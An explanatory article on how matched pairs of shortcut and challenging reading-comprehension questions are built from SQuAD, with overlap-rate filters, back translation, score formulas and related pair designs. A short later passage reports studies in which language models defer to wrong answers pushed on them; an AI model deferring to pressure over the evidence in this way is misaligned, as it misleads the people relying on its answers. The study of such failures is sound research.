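# Paired shortcut and reasoning questions: how matched synthetic datasets are built, controlled and read

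## What are shortcut questions, and why study them in matched pairs?

A shortcut question is one that a reader can answer with a surface trick, without understanding the relevant part of the passage. For example, if a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, a reader can answer with that date without reading the rest of the question. To measure how much a language model depends on such tricks, researchers can write each question in two versions, one that the trick answers and one that it doesn't, and compare the model's scores on them. The versions need to match in other respects, because if one also has a longer passage or odder wording, researchers can't tell which difference affected the scores.

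### Questions, passages and scores

*On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) defines machine reading comprehension as a task in which a system is given a single passage and must answer a single question about it. In the extractive form, the answer is a stretch of words copied from the passage.

The best-known extractive dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowd workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. They collected 107,785 questions with answers. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025),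 in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, report that SQuAD is still the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The paired datasets QWM-Para and SpM-Para also come from SQuAD.

Two scores are standard for SQuAD. Exact match is all or nothing. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1:

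$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* (precision) is the share of the predicted words that occur in the correct answer, and *R* (recall) is the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the prediction. If the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the prediction is "monsoon trough", the correct answer counts as four words because the scoring program ignores articles. Both predicted words occur in it, so *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while the exact match score is zero. When several people have answered the same question, the program takes the prediction's highest F1 against any of their answers. It then averages F1 over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues report an F1 of 0.868 for humans and 0.510 for their own simple statistical model.

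### Two shortcuts and the skill they bypass

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner et al., 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score well without acquiring all the intended knowledge. Two such shortcuts matter most for paired datasets.

*Question word matching* means answering by picking the only person, date or place that fits "who", "when" or "where". *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about when a journal called Scholastic came out. A careful reader would work out that "Scholastic journal", "Scholastic magazine" and "one-page journal" are the same publication, and that "begun" corresponds to "come out". But a reader can find the answer without any of these steps, because "September 1876"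 is the only time expression in the passage.

A model can often answer a question correctly from only its first few words. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) shortened SQuAD questions in this way and gave them to BiDAF, a neural reading model that had the best score on SQuAD when it appeared. Given only the word "When" and a passage about the theft of e-mails from Sony Pictures, BiDAF correctly answered "November 2014". Its F1 score was 0.446 with the first four words of every question, compared with 0.772 with the whole question.

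*Simple matching* means answering from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Ho and colleagues reproduce a SQuAD question that begins "Finding what helps to determine" and then names two kinds of geological fault. The passage contains a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine" and then names the same two kinds. A reader can find the answer, "the key bed", with no geology and hardly any English. SQuAD passages average about five sentences, yet Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of the questions the correct answer was in the sentence with the greatest word overlap.

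Both tricks bypass *paraphrasing*, the skill of recognising that two differently worded expressions mean the same thing. For example, one SQuAD question asks what the Rankine cycle is sometimes "called", where the passage uses "referred to". Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to make such cases common by telling crowd workers to use their own words and disabling copying from the paragraph. In a hand-checked sample of 192 questions, a third depended on synonyms. Gardner and colleagues nevertheless judge that the set-up encouraged workers to stay close to the text and replace a noun phrase with a question word.

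Models of the period did have trouble with paraphrases. Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, read 100 wrong answers from each of several models and attributed almost 15% of BiDAF's errors to paraphrasing. Surface cues still affect much newer models, at least when they recall facts without a passage. In *ShadowBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did markedly worse on little-known subjects when the question omitted the subject's name.

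A correct answer, though, doesn't show how the model reached it. "September 1876" is right whether the model worked through the three names for the journal or just picked out the date. Telling these methods apart requires questions on which they give different answers.

### Why sorting an existing dataset is not enough

An obvious way to study shortcuts is to split an existing dataset into questions that have a shortcut and questions that don't, then compare scores. Sugawara and colleagues did this for twelve datasets. They classed a question as hard if the model scored zero when given only the first two words of the question, and the correct answer was absent from the sentence that shared the most words with the question. They classed all other questions as easy. In SQuAD, 15.7% of questions were hard. BiDAF's F1 was 0.772 on the full set and 0.452 on the hard questions, which implies about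 0.83 on the easy ones.

It is tempting to read that difference of nearly 0.4 as the value of the shortcuts to the model. But the two piles contain different questions, and the questions differ in more than the shortcut. The researchers read 30 questions from each pile without knowing which pile they came from. Converted from percentages to counts, their judgements for SQuAD were these:

| What the annotators found | Easy (of 30) | Hard (of 30) |
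|---|---|---|
| Only one candidate answer in the passage | 7 | 3 |
| No unique correct answer | 1 | 4 |
| Word matching is enough | 13 | 5 |
| Paraphrasing needed | 4 | 6 |
| Outside knowledge needed | 5 | 11 |
| Mathematics or logic needed | 0 | 1 |

The counts are small, so no single row is strong evidence, but the largest increase is in outside knowledge, while paraphrasing barely changes. Paraphrasing also failed to separate easy from hard questions across the twelve datasets. Someone who used SQuAD's hard questions to test paraphrasing would more often be testing general knowledge. The ambiguous questions also distort the results, since a model can lose marks for a good answer that the annotators didn't list.

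Differences like these are *confounds*, meaning differences between the two groups, other than the shortcut, that could explain a difference in results. The annotation did not cover answer type, length or topic, and the evidence on those comes from other sources and is uneven.

Answer type is the clearest case. The statistical model of Rajpurkar and colleagues scored 0.721 on questions whose answer is a date and 0.312 on those whose answer is a verb phrase, while people scored 0.939 and 0.824. Question word matching also works best on dates, so a group of easy questions probably contains a disproportionate number of them. But dates are short and have a recognisable form, which would make them easier to extract even from a passage full of dates. Sorting questions therefore cannot show whether the model does better on dates because of question word matching or because dates are easier to extract.

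The effect of length depends on whether the answer or the passage is long. Wadhwa and colleagues found that errors on SQuAD rose with answer length up to about seven words, but systems did hardly worse on long passages than on short ones. *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain* (2022) also found a strong bias from answer length in systems trained on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a dataset of news articles.

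The concern about topic rests mostly on plausibility. A biography contains more names and dates than an article on an abstract concept, so the shortcut should be available more often for some topics than others. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) offers some evidence that this is less of a worry. It found no significant effect of passage source or length on difficulty, although it used newly written multiple-choice questions rather than sorted SQuAD questions.

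Other ways of sorting questions introduce other confounds. In *Difficulty Controllable Generation of Reading Comprehension Questions*, Gao, Bing and colleagues (2018) labelled a SQuAD question easy if two reading models both answered it correctly and hard if both failed. This gave 44,723 easy and 31,332 hard questions. Words from the question that also appeared in the answer sentence were on average 7.67 words from the answer in the easy group and 9.71 in the hard group. Drawing the groups from separate datasets is even riskier. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared mathematics problems from one collection with factual questions from another, and the two groups could be distinguished almost perfectly by prompt length alone.

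Sorting questions is still useful for comparing models. Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation set according to whether a given shortcut applies, and rank models by how much accuracy each loses on the questions without it. Every model is tested on the same two subsets, so the confounds distort a ranking less than they distort an estimate of the shortcut's own effect on accuracy. Sugawara and colleagues never proposed their hard subset as a new benchmark, and warned that such filtering may create new biases.

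### One source item, two versions

A little algebra makes the trouble exact. Let *E* be the easy questions, *H* the hard ones and $\bar{s}$ the model's average score, with a subscript for whether the shortcut is available. The difference that sorting yields is then a sum:

$$\bar{s}(E_{\text{with}}) - \bar{s}(H_{\text{without}}) = \underbrace{\bar{s}(E_{\text{with}}) - \bar{s}(E_{\text{without}})}_{\text{effect of the shortcut}} + \underbrace{\bar{s}(E_{\text{without}}) - \bar{s}(H_{\text{without}})}_{\text{other differences between the questions}}$$

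The quantity $\bar{s}(E_{\text{without}})$ is the model's score on the easy questions with the shortcut removed. An ordinary dataset contains no such questions, so researchers build matched pairs to supply them.

The maker starts from a *source item*, which is an original question with its passage and answer, and turns it into two versions. The *shortcut version* can be answered correctly with a named surface trick. In the *challenging version*, the trick no longer picks out the answer, so the reader needs the intended skill. Lai and colleagues say the availability of the shortcut should be the only independent variable, while dataset size, topic, answer type and even vocabulary stay as steady as possible.

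One of their items has the question "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging version, the passage gives both the year Luther entered the University of Erfurt (1501) and the year he received his master's degree (1506). Both years fit "when", so the reader has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version lacks the sentence about 1501, so any reader who looks for a date will find 1506. The question, the answer and the sentence that contains the answer are the same in both versions.

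A reader who understands the paraphrase can answer both versions, so success on the shortcut version alone doesn't show that the reader used the shortcut. The evidence for shortcut use is success on that version combined with failure on its partner. This pair is still not perfectly matched, because the shortcut version is also shorter.

### How this differs from contrast sets and counterfactual edits

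Researchers had edited examples in pairs before, usually to change the correct answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, without unnecessary changes. In one review, the "worst" scene in a sports film became the "wildest", and three stars became eight. The purpose was mainly to improve training data. If horror films get bad reviews in the original set, a model may learn to predict the verdict from the genre. Pairing each review with one of the same genre and the opposite verdict removes that correlation. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews had 79.3% accuracy on originals but 55.7% on rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it had 81.7% accuracy on originals and 92.0% on rewritten reviews.

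Kaushik and colleagues call a factor spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The number of dates in the Luther passage is spurious because the answer is still 1506 after 1501 is removed. In their study, workers edited what determines the label, whereas the maker of a matched pair edits the spurious factor.

A *contrast set* is a test item grouped with slightly edited versions that typically change the correct answer but keep the surface cues. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset makers write these versions by hand. In one passage, the agent Matt Helm must stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who is armed. Inserting "even though he is" before "armed" changes the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. A model that relies on the surrounding words will give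 the same answer both times and get one wrong. Under the paper's strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

A contrast set changes the correct answer while leaving the cues in place. In a matched pair, the answer normally stays the same and only the cue changes. This difference affects what a low score means. Failure on a contrast set shows that the model missed a difference that matters, even if the makers don't know which cue misled it. Failure on a matched pair can be traced to one specific shortcut, provided the versions really do match, but it gives no information about shortcuts the makers didn't think of.

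Gardner and colleagues point out that changing the correct answer automatically is very hard, because in most cases it takes a program that can already do the task. They estimate that one person needs about a week to produce roughly a thousand items. Machine translation, however, can reword a sentence while keeping its meaning, and deleting a sentence with a competing date is even easier. That is why QWM-Para and SpM-Para could each include thousands of pairs.

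## How are the two versions made from one source question?

Lai and colleagues generated QWM-Para and SpM-Para automatically from SQuAD. The two versions in each pair have the same question and correct answer but different passages. The shortcut is question word matching in QWM-Para and simple matching in SpM-Para. The program deletes sentences from the passage to make question word matching possible, and adds a sentence to make simple matching possible.

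They chose SQuAD because most of its questions depend on a single sentence, which a reader can find by simple matching. The program can therefore create a paraphrasing challenge by rewording only the question or only the *answer sentence*, the sentence in the passage that contains the answer. Questions in some newer datasets require evidence from several documents and would probably need more rewriting.

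### Back translation and the overlap rate

The program rewords text by *back translation*, which means translating it into other languages and back. Lai and colleagues used Baidu Translate to go from English to German to Chinese and back to English. They don't explain why they chose this route. Each extra translation probably changes more of the wording, which is what they wanted, but it can also lose the meaning.

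To check whether the wording has changed enough, the program computes an *overlap rate*. This is the share of the question's content words that appear in the answer sentence:

$$\text{overlap}(Q,S)=\frac{\text{number of content words of } Q \text{ that appear in } S}{\text{number of content words of } Q}$$

Here *Q* is the question and *S* is the answer sentence. Content words are all words except stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "do"). The program uses Stanford CoreNLP, a text analysis toolkit, to identify stop words and to find the names, dates and places that QWM-Para depends on.

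One of the questions in SpM-Para is "Why do these defections occur?" The passage is about Kenyan athletes who leave to compete for other countries, and the answer is "economic or financial factors". Without the stop words "why", "do" and "these", the question has two content words, "defections" and "occur". The overlap rates for the original answer sentence and its back-translated form are:

| Answer sentence | Content words found | Overlap rate |
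|---|---|---|
| Original: "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors." | defections, occur | 2/2 = 100% |
| Back-translated: "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors." | none | 0/2 = 0% |

The program treats simple word matching as possible if the rate is at least 75%, and as impossible if the rate is at most 25%. It excludes sentences with rates in between, because it is unclear whether word matching would work on them. Lai and colleagues call these thresholds empirical and report no tests of other values.

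Because matches are counted in whole words, the thresholds are strictest for short questions. If a question has two or three content words, the original sentence must contain all of them and the paraphrase none. With four content words, the original sentence needs at least three and the paraphrase may keep one. With eight, the original sentence needs at least six and the paraphrase may keep two. Sugawara and colleagues counted an average of 11.8 tokens per question in SQuAD's development set. If about half are stop words or punctuation, a typical question has around six content words, so the original sentence must contain at least five and the paraphrase at most one.

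For short questions, the result also depends heavily on the list of stop words. If "why" counted as a content word, the original sentence about defections would contain two of the three content words (67%), and the program would discard the item because the overlap was too low. If "these" counted instead, the paraphrase would contain one of three (33%), and the program would discard the item because the overlap was too high.

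Lai and colleagues also require exact matches, so a word counts only if it appears in the same form. Sugawara and colleagues instead reduced question words to their stems before counting overlap, so that "occur" could match "occurred". One question in QWM-Para asks where the president of Brazil lives, and the answer sentence mentions "the presidential residence". Under exact matching, "president" and "presidential" count as different words, although a person skimming for familiar words would probably spot the connection. Some questions with a low overlap rate may therefore still be answerable by a slightly more flexible version of simple matching.

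A low overlap rate also doesn't guarantee that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Here "defections" was mistranslated as "errors", yet the overlap rate is 0%, as it would be for a perfect paraphrase. The 25% threshold may favour mistranslations, because a faithful translation will often bring back the original words. Lai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the few unanswerable questions were due to wrong paraphrases.

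### QWM-Para: deleting the rival answers

Question word matching only works if the question word determines what kind of answer to look for. The program therefore keeps only questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where". "Why" and "how" don't correspond to a type of entity that CoreNLP could pick out.

This test is crude, as two questions from SQuAD's *Martin Luther* page show. "In 1517 who was Luther's bishop?" asks for a person, but the program would discard it because it begins with "in". "Where were Tetzel's teachings in line with Church dogma?" begins with a suitable word, but the answer is "indulgences for the living", which isn't a place. The published algorithm doesn't check the type of the answer, so unless a later filter removed a question like the second, it would end up in a pair whose shortcut version has no working shortcut.

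The program then checks the answer sentence for *rivals*, other entities that fit the question word, and discards the question if it finds one. For example, SQuAD's question "When did Martin Luther receive his Doctor of Theology?" has the answer 19 October 1512, but the same sentence says that Luther joined the senate of the theological faculty on 21 October 1512. The program makes a shortcut version by deleting whole sentences, and it can't delete the answer sentence, so a reader looking only for a date would still have two to choose from.

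How well this filter works depends on CoreNLP. In the question about the president of Brazil, the answer is "Palácio da Alvorada", and the answer sentence also gives the English name, "Palace of the Dawn". The English name is also a place name, so it is strictly a rival, but Lai and colleagues describe the Portuguese name as the only location name in the shortcut version. CoreNLP presumably failed to recognise the English one.

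After these two checks, the program back-translates the question, leaves the passage unchanged, and discards the item if the new question's overlap rate with the answer sentence is above 25%. Lai and colleagues illustrate this step with the question "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" The answer sentence says that Forbes Magazine "rated Beyonce as the most powerful female musician", so the original question overlaps with it completely. Back translation produces "Who was named the most influential music girl?" The new question shares only "the" and "most" with the answer sentence.

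This filter is meant to rule out the other shortcut, simple matching. If the overlap rate were high, a reader could use that shortcut to answer the challenging version without recognising any paraphrase. Both versions contain the reworded question and the same answer sentence, so the rate is equally low in both. The program sets no minimum overlap for the original question, however, so some of the difference in wording may come from SQuAD's crowd workers and not from back translation.

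Finally, the program copies the passage and deletes from the copy every sentence that contains a rival but not the answer. The reworded question forms the challenging version when paired with the full passage and the shortcut version when paired with the shortened one. In the Beyonce example, the next sentence is about an album she released with Lisa. Both names fit "who", so a reader of the full passage has to connect "most influential music girl" with "most powerful female musician". In the shortened passage, Beyonce is the only person left.

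The rule must keep the answer sentence, but because it keeps every sentence that contains the answer, it also keeps any others that repeat it. If the text had said "Beyonce released a new album with Lisa" instead of "She released a new album with Lisa", the sentence would have stayed and Lisa would still be a rival in the shortcut version. This is most likely when the answer is the main character of the passage, because the text will mention that person's name often.

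The published algorithm also doesn't check that the passage contains a rival. If there is none, the program has nothing to delete and the two versions are identical. Such a pair would add nothing to the comparison, and a reader could answer its "challenging" version using the question word alone. Lai and colleagues don't say whether they removed these pairs.

### The Luther question as a pair

The question "When did Luther graduate?" shows how much the deletion step can remove. Its two content words, "Luther" and "graduate", are both absent from the answer sentence, which says that "he" received his master's degree. The overlap rate is therefore 0%. SQuAD's passage has three sentences, and as Lai and colleagues print the pair, only one of them is left in the shortcut version:

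| Sentence in SQuAD's passage | Challenging version | Shortcut version |
|---|---|---|
| Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 | Kept | Deleted |
| Luther had to wake at four every morning | Kept | Deleted |
| Luther received his master's degree (the answer sentence) | Kept | Kept |

The first sentence had to be removed because it contains a rival date, 1501. The second sentence has no year, but "four" and "every morning" are also expressions of time, and CoreNLP probably counted at least one of them as a rival.

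The printed example doesn't quite match its source. Lai and colleagues give the answer as 1506, whereas SQuAD has 1505. SQuAD also words the question differently, as "In what year did Luther get his degree?" Back translation could plausibly turn this into "When did Luther graduate?", but the published algorithm checks the first word before it translates, so it should have discarded a question that begins with "in". Perhaps the actual program treated "in what year" as equivalent to "when", or checked the first word after translation, or perhaps the authors edited the example for the paper. Someone rebuilding QWM-Para from the published steps alone might get a somewhat different set of questions.

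Even in the challenging version, a reader who sees that the answer must be a year and picks one at random has a one-in-two chance of being right. Lai and colleagues therefore also built a variant, QWM/subs-Para, in which they replaced the entities.

### SpM-Para: replacing or keeping the original sentence

SpM-Para accepts questions of every kind, including "why" questions such as the one about defections. The first requirement is that the question's overlap rate with the answer sentence is at least 75%, which is meant to ensure that simple matching will work in the shortcut version. The rate measures overlap with the answer sentence only, so another sentence in the passage could overlap even more.

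The program then back-translates the answer sentence and leaves the question as it is, the reverse of what it does for QWM-Para. Simple matching depends on the similarity between the question and the answer sentence, so one of them has to change to make the challenging version. Rewording the question would leave the two versions with different questions, so the program changes only the passage.

Back-translating the passage might alter the answer itself, a problem that QWM-Para doesn't have. If "economic or financial factors" came back as "economic or financial reasons", the passage would no longer contain the listed answer, and even a reader who understood everything would lose marks. The program therefore discards the item if the exact answer is missing from the new sentence. This probably favours short answers, such as names and numbers, because each extra word is another that the translation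 might change.

The overlap rate between the question and the new sentence must also be at most 25%. Because the earlier requirement was at least 75%, the rate falls by at least 50 percentage points in every pair. In the defections item, it falls by the full 100 points.

The program makes the challenging version by replacing the original answer sentence with the back-translated one, and the shortcut version by keeping both. In the Beyonce example, both versions include the back-translated sentence, in which Forbes Magazine named her "the most influential music creator". Only the shortcut version also includes the original sentence with "the most powerful female musician", which the question repeats almost word for word.

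Lai and colleagues kept the paraphrased sentence in the shortcut version so that a reader could find the answer either by paraphrasing or by matching words. The shortcut passage therefore contains everything in the challenging passage plus one sentence. The original SQuAD passage alone would have differed from the challenging one in two ways, by having the matching sentence and lacking the paraphrased one. QWM-Para follows the same principle, because its shortcut version keeps the reworded question and can still be answered by someone who understands it.

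### Why the sentences are shuffled

After making the two passages for SpM-Para, the program shuffles the sentences in each. Lai and colleagues had inserted the paraphrased sentence directly before the original, so without shuffling, every shortcut passage would contain two neighbouring sentences with the same answer. A model could learn to look for that pattern and ignore the question. Shuffling usually separates the two sentences, but a model could still learn to pick a phrase that occurs in two similar sentences. That strategy differs from simple matching and is available only in the shortcut version.

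Shuffling could also make a passage harder to understand, for example by putting "she" before the name it refers to. Lai and colleagues assume that this rarely matters because the evidence for an answer is usually in one sentence. They cite a 2020 experiment by Sugawara and others, in which shuffling the sentences of SQuAD passages lowered the performance of the language model BERT-large by only about 1.2%.

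That result is reassuring for SQuAD, but less so for the challenging half of SpM-Para. In an ordinary SQuAD passage, a model can often find the answer sentence by the words it shares with the question, wherever the sentence is. Back translation removes those words, so context may matter more. A reader who sees "these errors" right after a sentence about athletes' defections can work out what "errors" means. If shuffling moves the sentence to the start of the passage, "these" has nothing to refer to. The shortcut version is affected less because the original sentence still contains "defections". Some of the difference in scores between the two versions may therefore come from lost context rather than the difficulty of recognising a paraphrase.

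### Answers that occur twice

The shortcut version of SpM-Para contains two answer sentences, so the correct answer appears at least twice in the passage. This affects training but not the F1 score, which ignores position. An extractive model learns to assign a probability to each stretch of the passage. Usually, only one position counts as correct, and the model incurs a penalty, called the loss, when it assigns that position a low probability. Here, that would penalize a model for choosing the right words in the other sentence.

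Lai and colleagues avoid this with a method from Pang and others (2019). They combine the probabilities of all occurrences of the answer before they compute the loss. If the combination is a simple sum, the loss for an answer with two occurrences is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln(p_1 + p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the answer in the original and paraphrased sentences. Suppose a model gives these a probability of 0.6 and 0.3. If only the paraphrased sentence counted as correct, the loss would be $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.20. With both occurrences combined, it is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11.

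The combined loss accepts the answer's position in either the original sentence or the paraphrase. This is fairer, and it also lets Lai and colleagues observe which way of finding the answer the model learns. Training would push the model towards simple matching if only the position in the original sentence counted, and away from it if only the position in the paraphrase did.

### What the versions share, and how many pairs there are

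Although the question and the correct answer are the same within every pair, the two datasets change the passage in quite different ways:

| | QWM-Para | SpM-Para |
|---|---|---|
| Question in both versions | Back-translated | Original |
| Answer sentence in the challenging version | Original | Back-translated |
| Answer sentence in the shortcut version | Original | Original and back-translated |
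| Other sentences | Shortcut version lacks those with rivals | Same in both versions |
| Sentence order | As in SQuAD, apart from deletions | Shuffled separately in each version |
| Length of the shortcut passage | Usually shorter | One sentence longer |

The length difference between the two versions runs in opposite directions in QWM-Para and SpM-Para. If a model did better on shorter passages, this would exaggerate the shortcut's effect in QWM-Para and understate it in SpM-Para. A result that appears in both datasets is therefore harder to explain by passage length than a result that appears in only one.

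Lai and colleagues made the training pairs from SQuAD's training set and the test pairs from its development set:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWM-Para | 6,306 | 766 | 7,072 |
| SpM-Para | 7,562 | 952 | 8,514 |

The filters remove most SQuAD questions. Only about 7% of the 10,570 in the development set became test pairs in QWM-Para, and about 9% did in SpM-Para. Lai and colleagues don't report how many questions each filter removed. For SpM-Para, the largest loss probably comes after translation, because the translation must change nearly every content word that the question shares with the sentence while leaving the answer intact. The surviving questions are unlikely to be typical of SQuAD, but this doesn't bias the comparison within a pair.

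Because every item exists in both versions, Lai and colleagues can also vary the proportion of shortcut questions in the training data without changing the number of questions or the source items. For example, they can use the shortcut version for 10% or 90% of the 6,306 training items in QWM-Para and the challenging version for the rest.

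## What other ways are there to build a pair?

Lai and colleagues create the difference within a pair by editing the passage. Other researchers edit the question, add a cue to the prompt, or write the shortcut into the rules of a program that generates whole problems. Each choice has its own risks:

| Where the edit is | What stays the same | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Question and usually the answer | Length, coherence and meaning of the passage |
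| Question | Passage or answer options | Meaning or difficulty of the question |
| Added cue | All of the original text | Length of the prompt, and any reaction to extra text as such |
| Rules of a generator | Vocabulary, format and sentence patterns | Hidden statistical patterns, and the fit between the text and the answer key |

### Four places to make the edit

A language model can now make passage edits that once needed a translation program. *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (2023) uses a set of editing prompts to build its dataset, *ShortcutQA*, partly from SQuAD. One prompt is for rewording the answer sentence without the question's words while keeping the answer intact. This serves the same purpose as back translation in SpM-Para, except that the prompt lists the words to avoid. Another prompt is for writing a distractor, a sentence that shares many words with the question but answers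 a slightly different one. If the distractor is too close to the question, the edited passage may have two defensible answers.

Another way to build a pair is to change only the question and keep the passage the same. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), both halves of a pair share a list of clues about houses and their attributes, and only the final question differs. The researchers push a wrong answer on the model, and the two questions differ in the minimum number of clues needed to refute it, which is 4, 8, 12 or 16 for the deep questions. Because the clues are identical, their length and vocabulary can't explain a difference in results. But the questions differ in content, so one could be easier for a reason unrelated to the number of clues needed.

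Adding a cue to a question changes it less than the other ways of building a pair. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions and adds a note that attributes a wrong option to some source. Each of 5,000 questions appears under 11 conditions, and the researchers compare every answer given with a cue to the same model's answer without one. A model might change its answer in response to any extra text, so one condition adds neutral filler instead. The researchers can then count how often filler alone moves a model from the right answer to the option the cue would have recommended. They also spread the recommended options evenly over the letters, because otherwise a model that tends to pick option A could appear to defer to the source.

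This control is cleaner than any in QWM-Para or SpM-Para, but the shortcut is artificial. Deferring to a named source may have little to do with matching words in ordinary passages.

With a generator, the researcher writes the shortcut and the correct method as exact rules. The generator can then produce as many items as needed on which the two rules give the same answer or different answers.

### When the shortcut is right, useless or wrong

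A surface trick can give the right answer, no definite answer or a wrong answer. The shortcut version of a pair is built so that the trick gives the right answer. The challenging version, as defined so far, only requires that it doesn't, so the trick may give either no definite answer or a wrong one. In a *misleading version*, the trick gives a wrong answer.

Adding a sentence to a passage can make simple matching misleading. For example, suppose the question is "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" and the passage calls Beyonce "the most influential music creator". If the invented sentence "Forbes Magazine rated Lisa as the most powerful female dancer" is added, simple matching leads to Lisa. Question word matching is much harder to make misleading. The correct answer to an extractive "who" question is a person in the passage, so adding other people stops the shortcut from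 singling out one answer, but the right person is still a candidate.

The challenging half of SpM-Para probably mixes the two cases, because the overlap rate ignores the other sentences in the passage. Simple matching gives a wrong answer if one of those sentences shares the most words with the question, and no answer if several sentences tie. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) sorts existing questions rather than building pairs, but it also puts both cases under one label. In its "anti-shortcut" examples for word matching, the answer is outside the sentence most similar to the question, so the shortcut gives a wrong answer. In those for type matching, several candidates have the right type, so the shortcut doesn't single one out.

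The distinction matters because the two kinds of version measure different things. Suppose a model follows the trick on a share *s* of items whenever the trick gives an answer. Otherwise it uses its paraphrasing skill, which succeeds with probability *k*. Ignoring lucky guesses, its expected scores are:

$$\text{shortcut} = s+(1-s)k \qquad \text{challenging} = k \qquad \text{misleading} = (1-s)k$$

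Here "challenging" means that the trick gives no definite answer. Three invented models show what follows:

| Model | *s* | *k* | Shortcut | Challenging | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, often uses the trick | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Less skilled, never uses the trick | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Less skilled, often uses the trick | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

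The challenging score measures whether the model can answer without the trick, while the misleading score also depends on which method the model follows when the trick and its reasoning disagree. The difference between the shortcut and challenging scores is *s*(1 − *k*), so it shrinks as skill improves, even if the model uses the trick as often as before. It is zero for the skilled model in the table, even though that model follows the trick on 40% of items. The difference between the shortcut and misleading scores is *s*. Real models don't fit these formulas exactly, since a model may detect a conflict and reason more carefully, but a small gap between the shortcut and challenging scores doesn't rule out heavy use of the shortcut.

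*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests only items where the shortcut agrees with or contradicts the correct answer. In its arithmetic task, the model must say whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. Both rules give "yes" for 7 and 6. For 7 and 1, the shortcut gives "yes" but the correct answer is "no". The shortcut always gives an answer, so the task has no items where it is indecisive. Half of the 1,000 test items agree with the shortcut and half contradict it.

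After standard training, a small model got 3.2% of the items right where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model must have followed the shortcut, or something very like it, almost every time. Items where the shortcut favors neither answer can't provide such direct evidence, because a model that relies on it can only guess and so scores near chance.

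The 3.2% is weaker evidence that models prefer shortcuts by nature. Cao and colleagues made 70% of the training data follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. If this means that the shortcut rule set the labels for that 70%, most training answers were wrong wherever the rules disagreed, and the model learned the shortcut from those labels. The paper also reports a "clean" accuracy of 77.6%, defined as accuracy on the half where the rules agree. That is hard to reconcile with 3.2% on the other half, since a model that nearly always follows the shortcut should get nearly all agreeing items right. The two rules agree on 75% of all pairs of digits from 0 to 9, so the 77.6% may come from a test set that wasn't split.

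Misleading items also let researchers predict which mistake a model will make. In the Stroop test from psychology, people see a printed colour word and name the colour of the ink. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a text version. Their accuracy fell from 0.926 when the word and colour agreed to 0.555 when they conflicted, while human accuracy fell only from 0.976 to 0.925. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about five-sixths of their errors. The drop in accuracy alone would not have ruled out general confusion.

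*MWE-ECL* (2026) uses a neutral version to measure separately how much the right cue helps and how much the wrong one hurts, which a comparison of agreement with conflict doesn't show. It tests whether models use distant context to choose between senses of an expression. Neutral surrounding text is replaced with a cue to either the correct sense or the competing one, and the effect of each cue is the score with that cue minus the score with neutral text.

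### Paraphrases written by language models

Many recent studies use a language model to reword the text, but simply asking for a paraphrase may not change enough. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, warn that without further instructions a paraphraser repeats a question almost verbatim. They prompt Claude Opus 4.6 to reuse as little of the original wording as the language allows and to change the vocabulary, word order and sentence structure. The model must also preserve every number, unit, symbol, equation and name, and keep the question equally difficult.

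Sun and colleagues used paraphrases as a control in their study, which compares the written reasoning that models give for the same question in different languages. When English and Chinese reasoning differ, the language may be responsible, or any change of wording might have had the same effect. They therefore also gave GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded English questions, about 100 from each of three benchmarks. They scored the similarity of the reasoning steps from 0 to 1 when both answers were correct.

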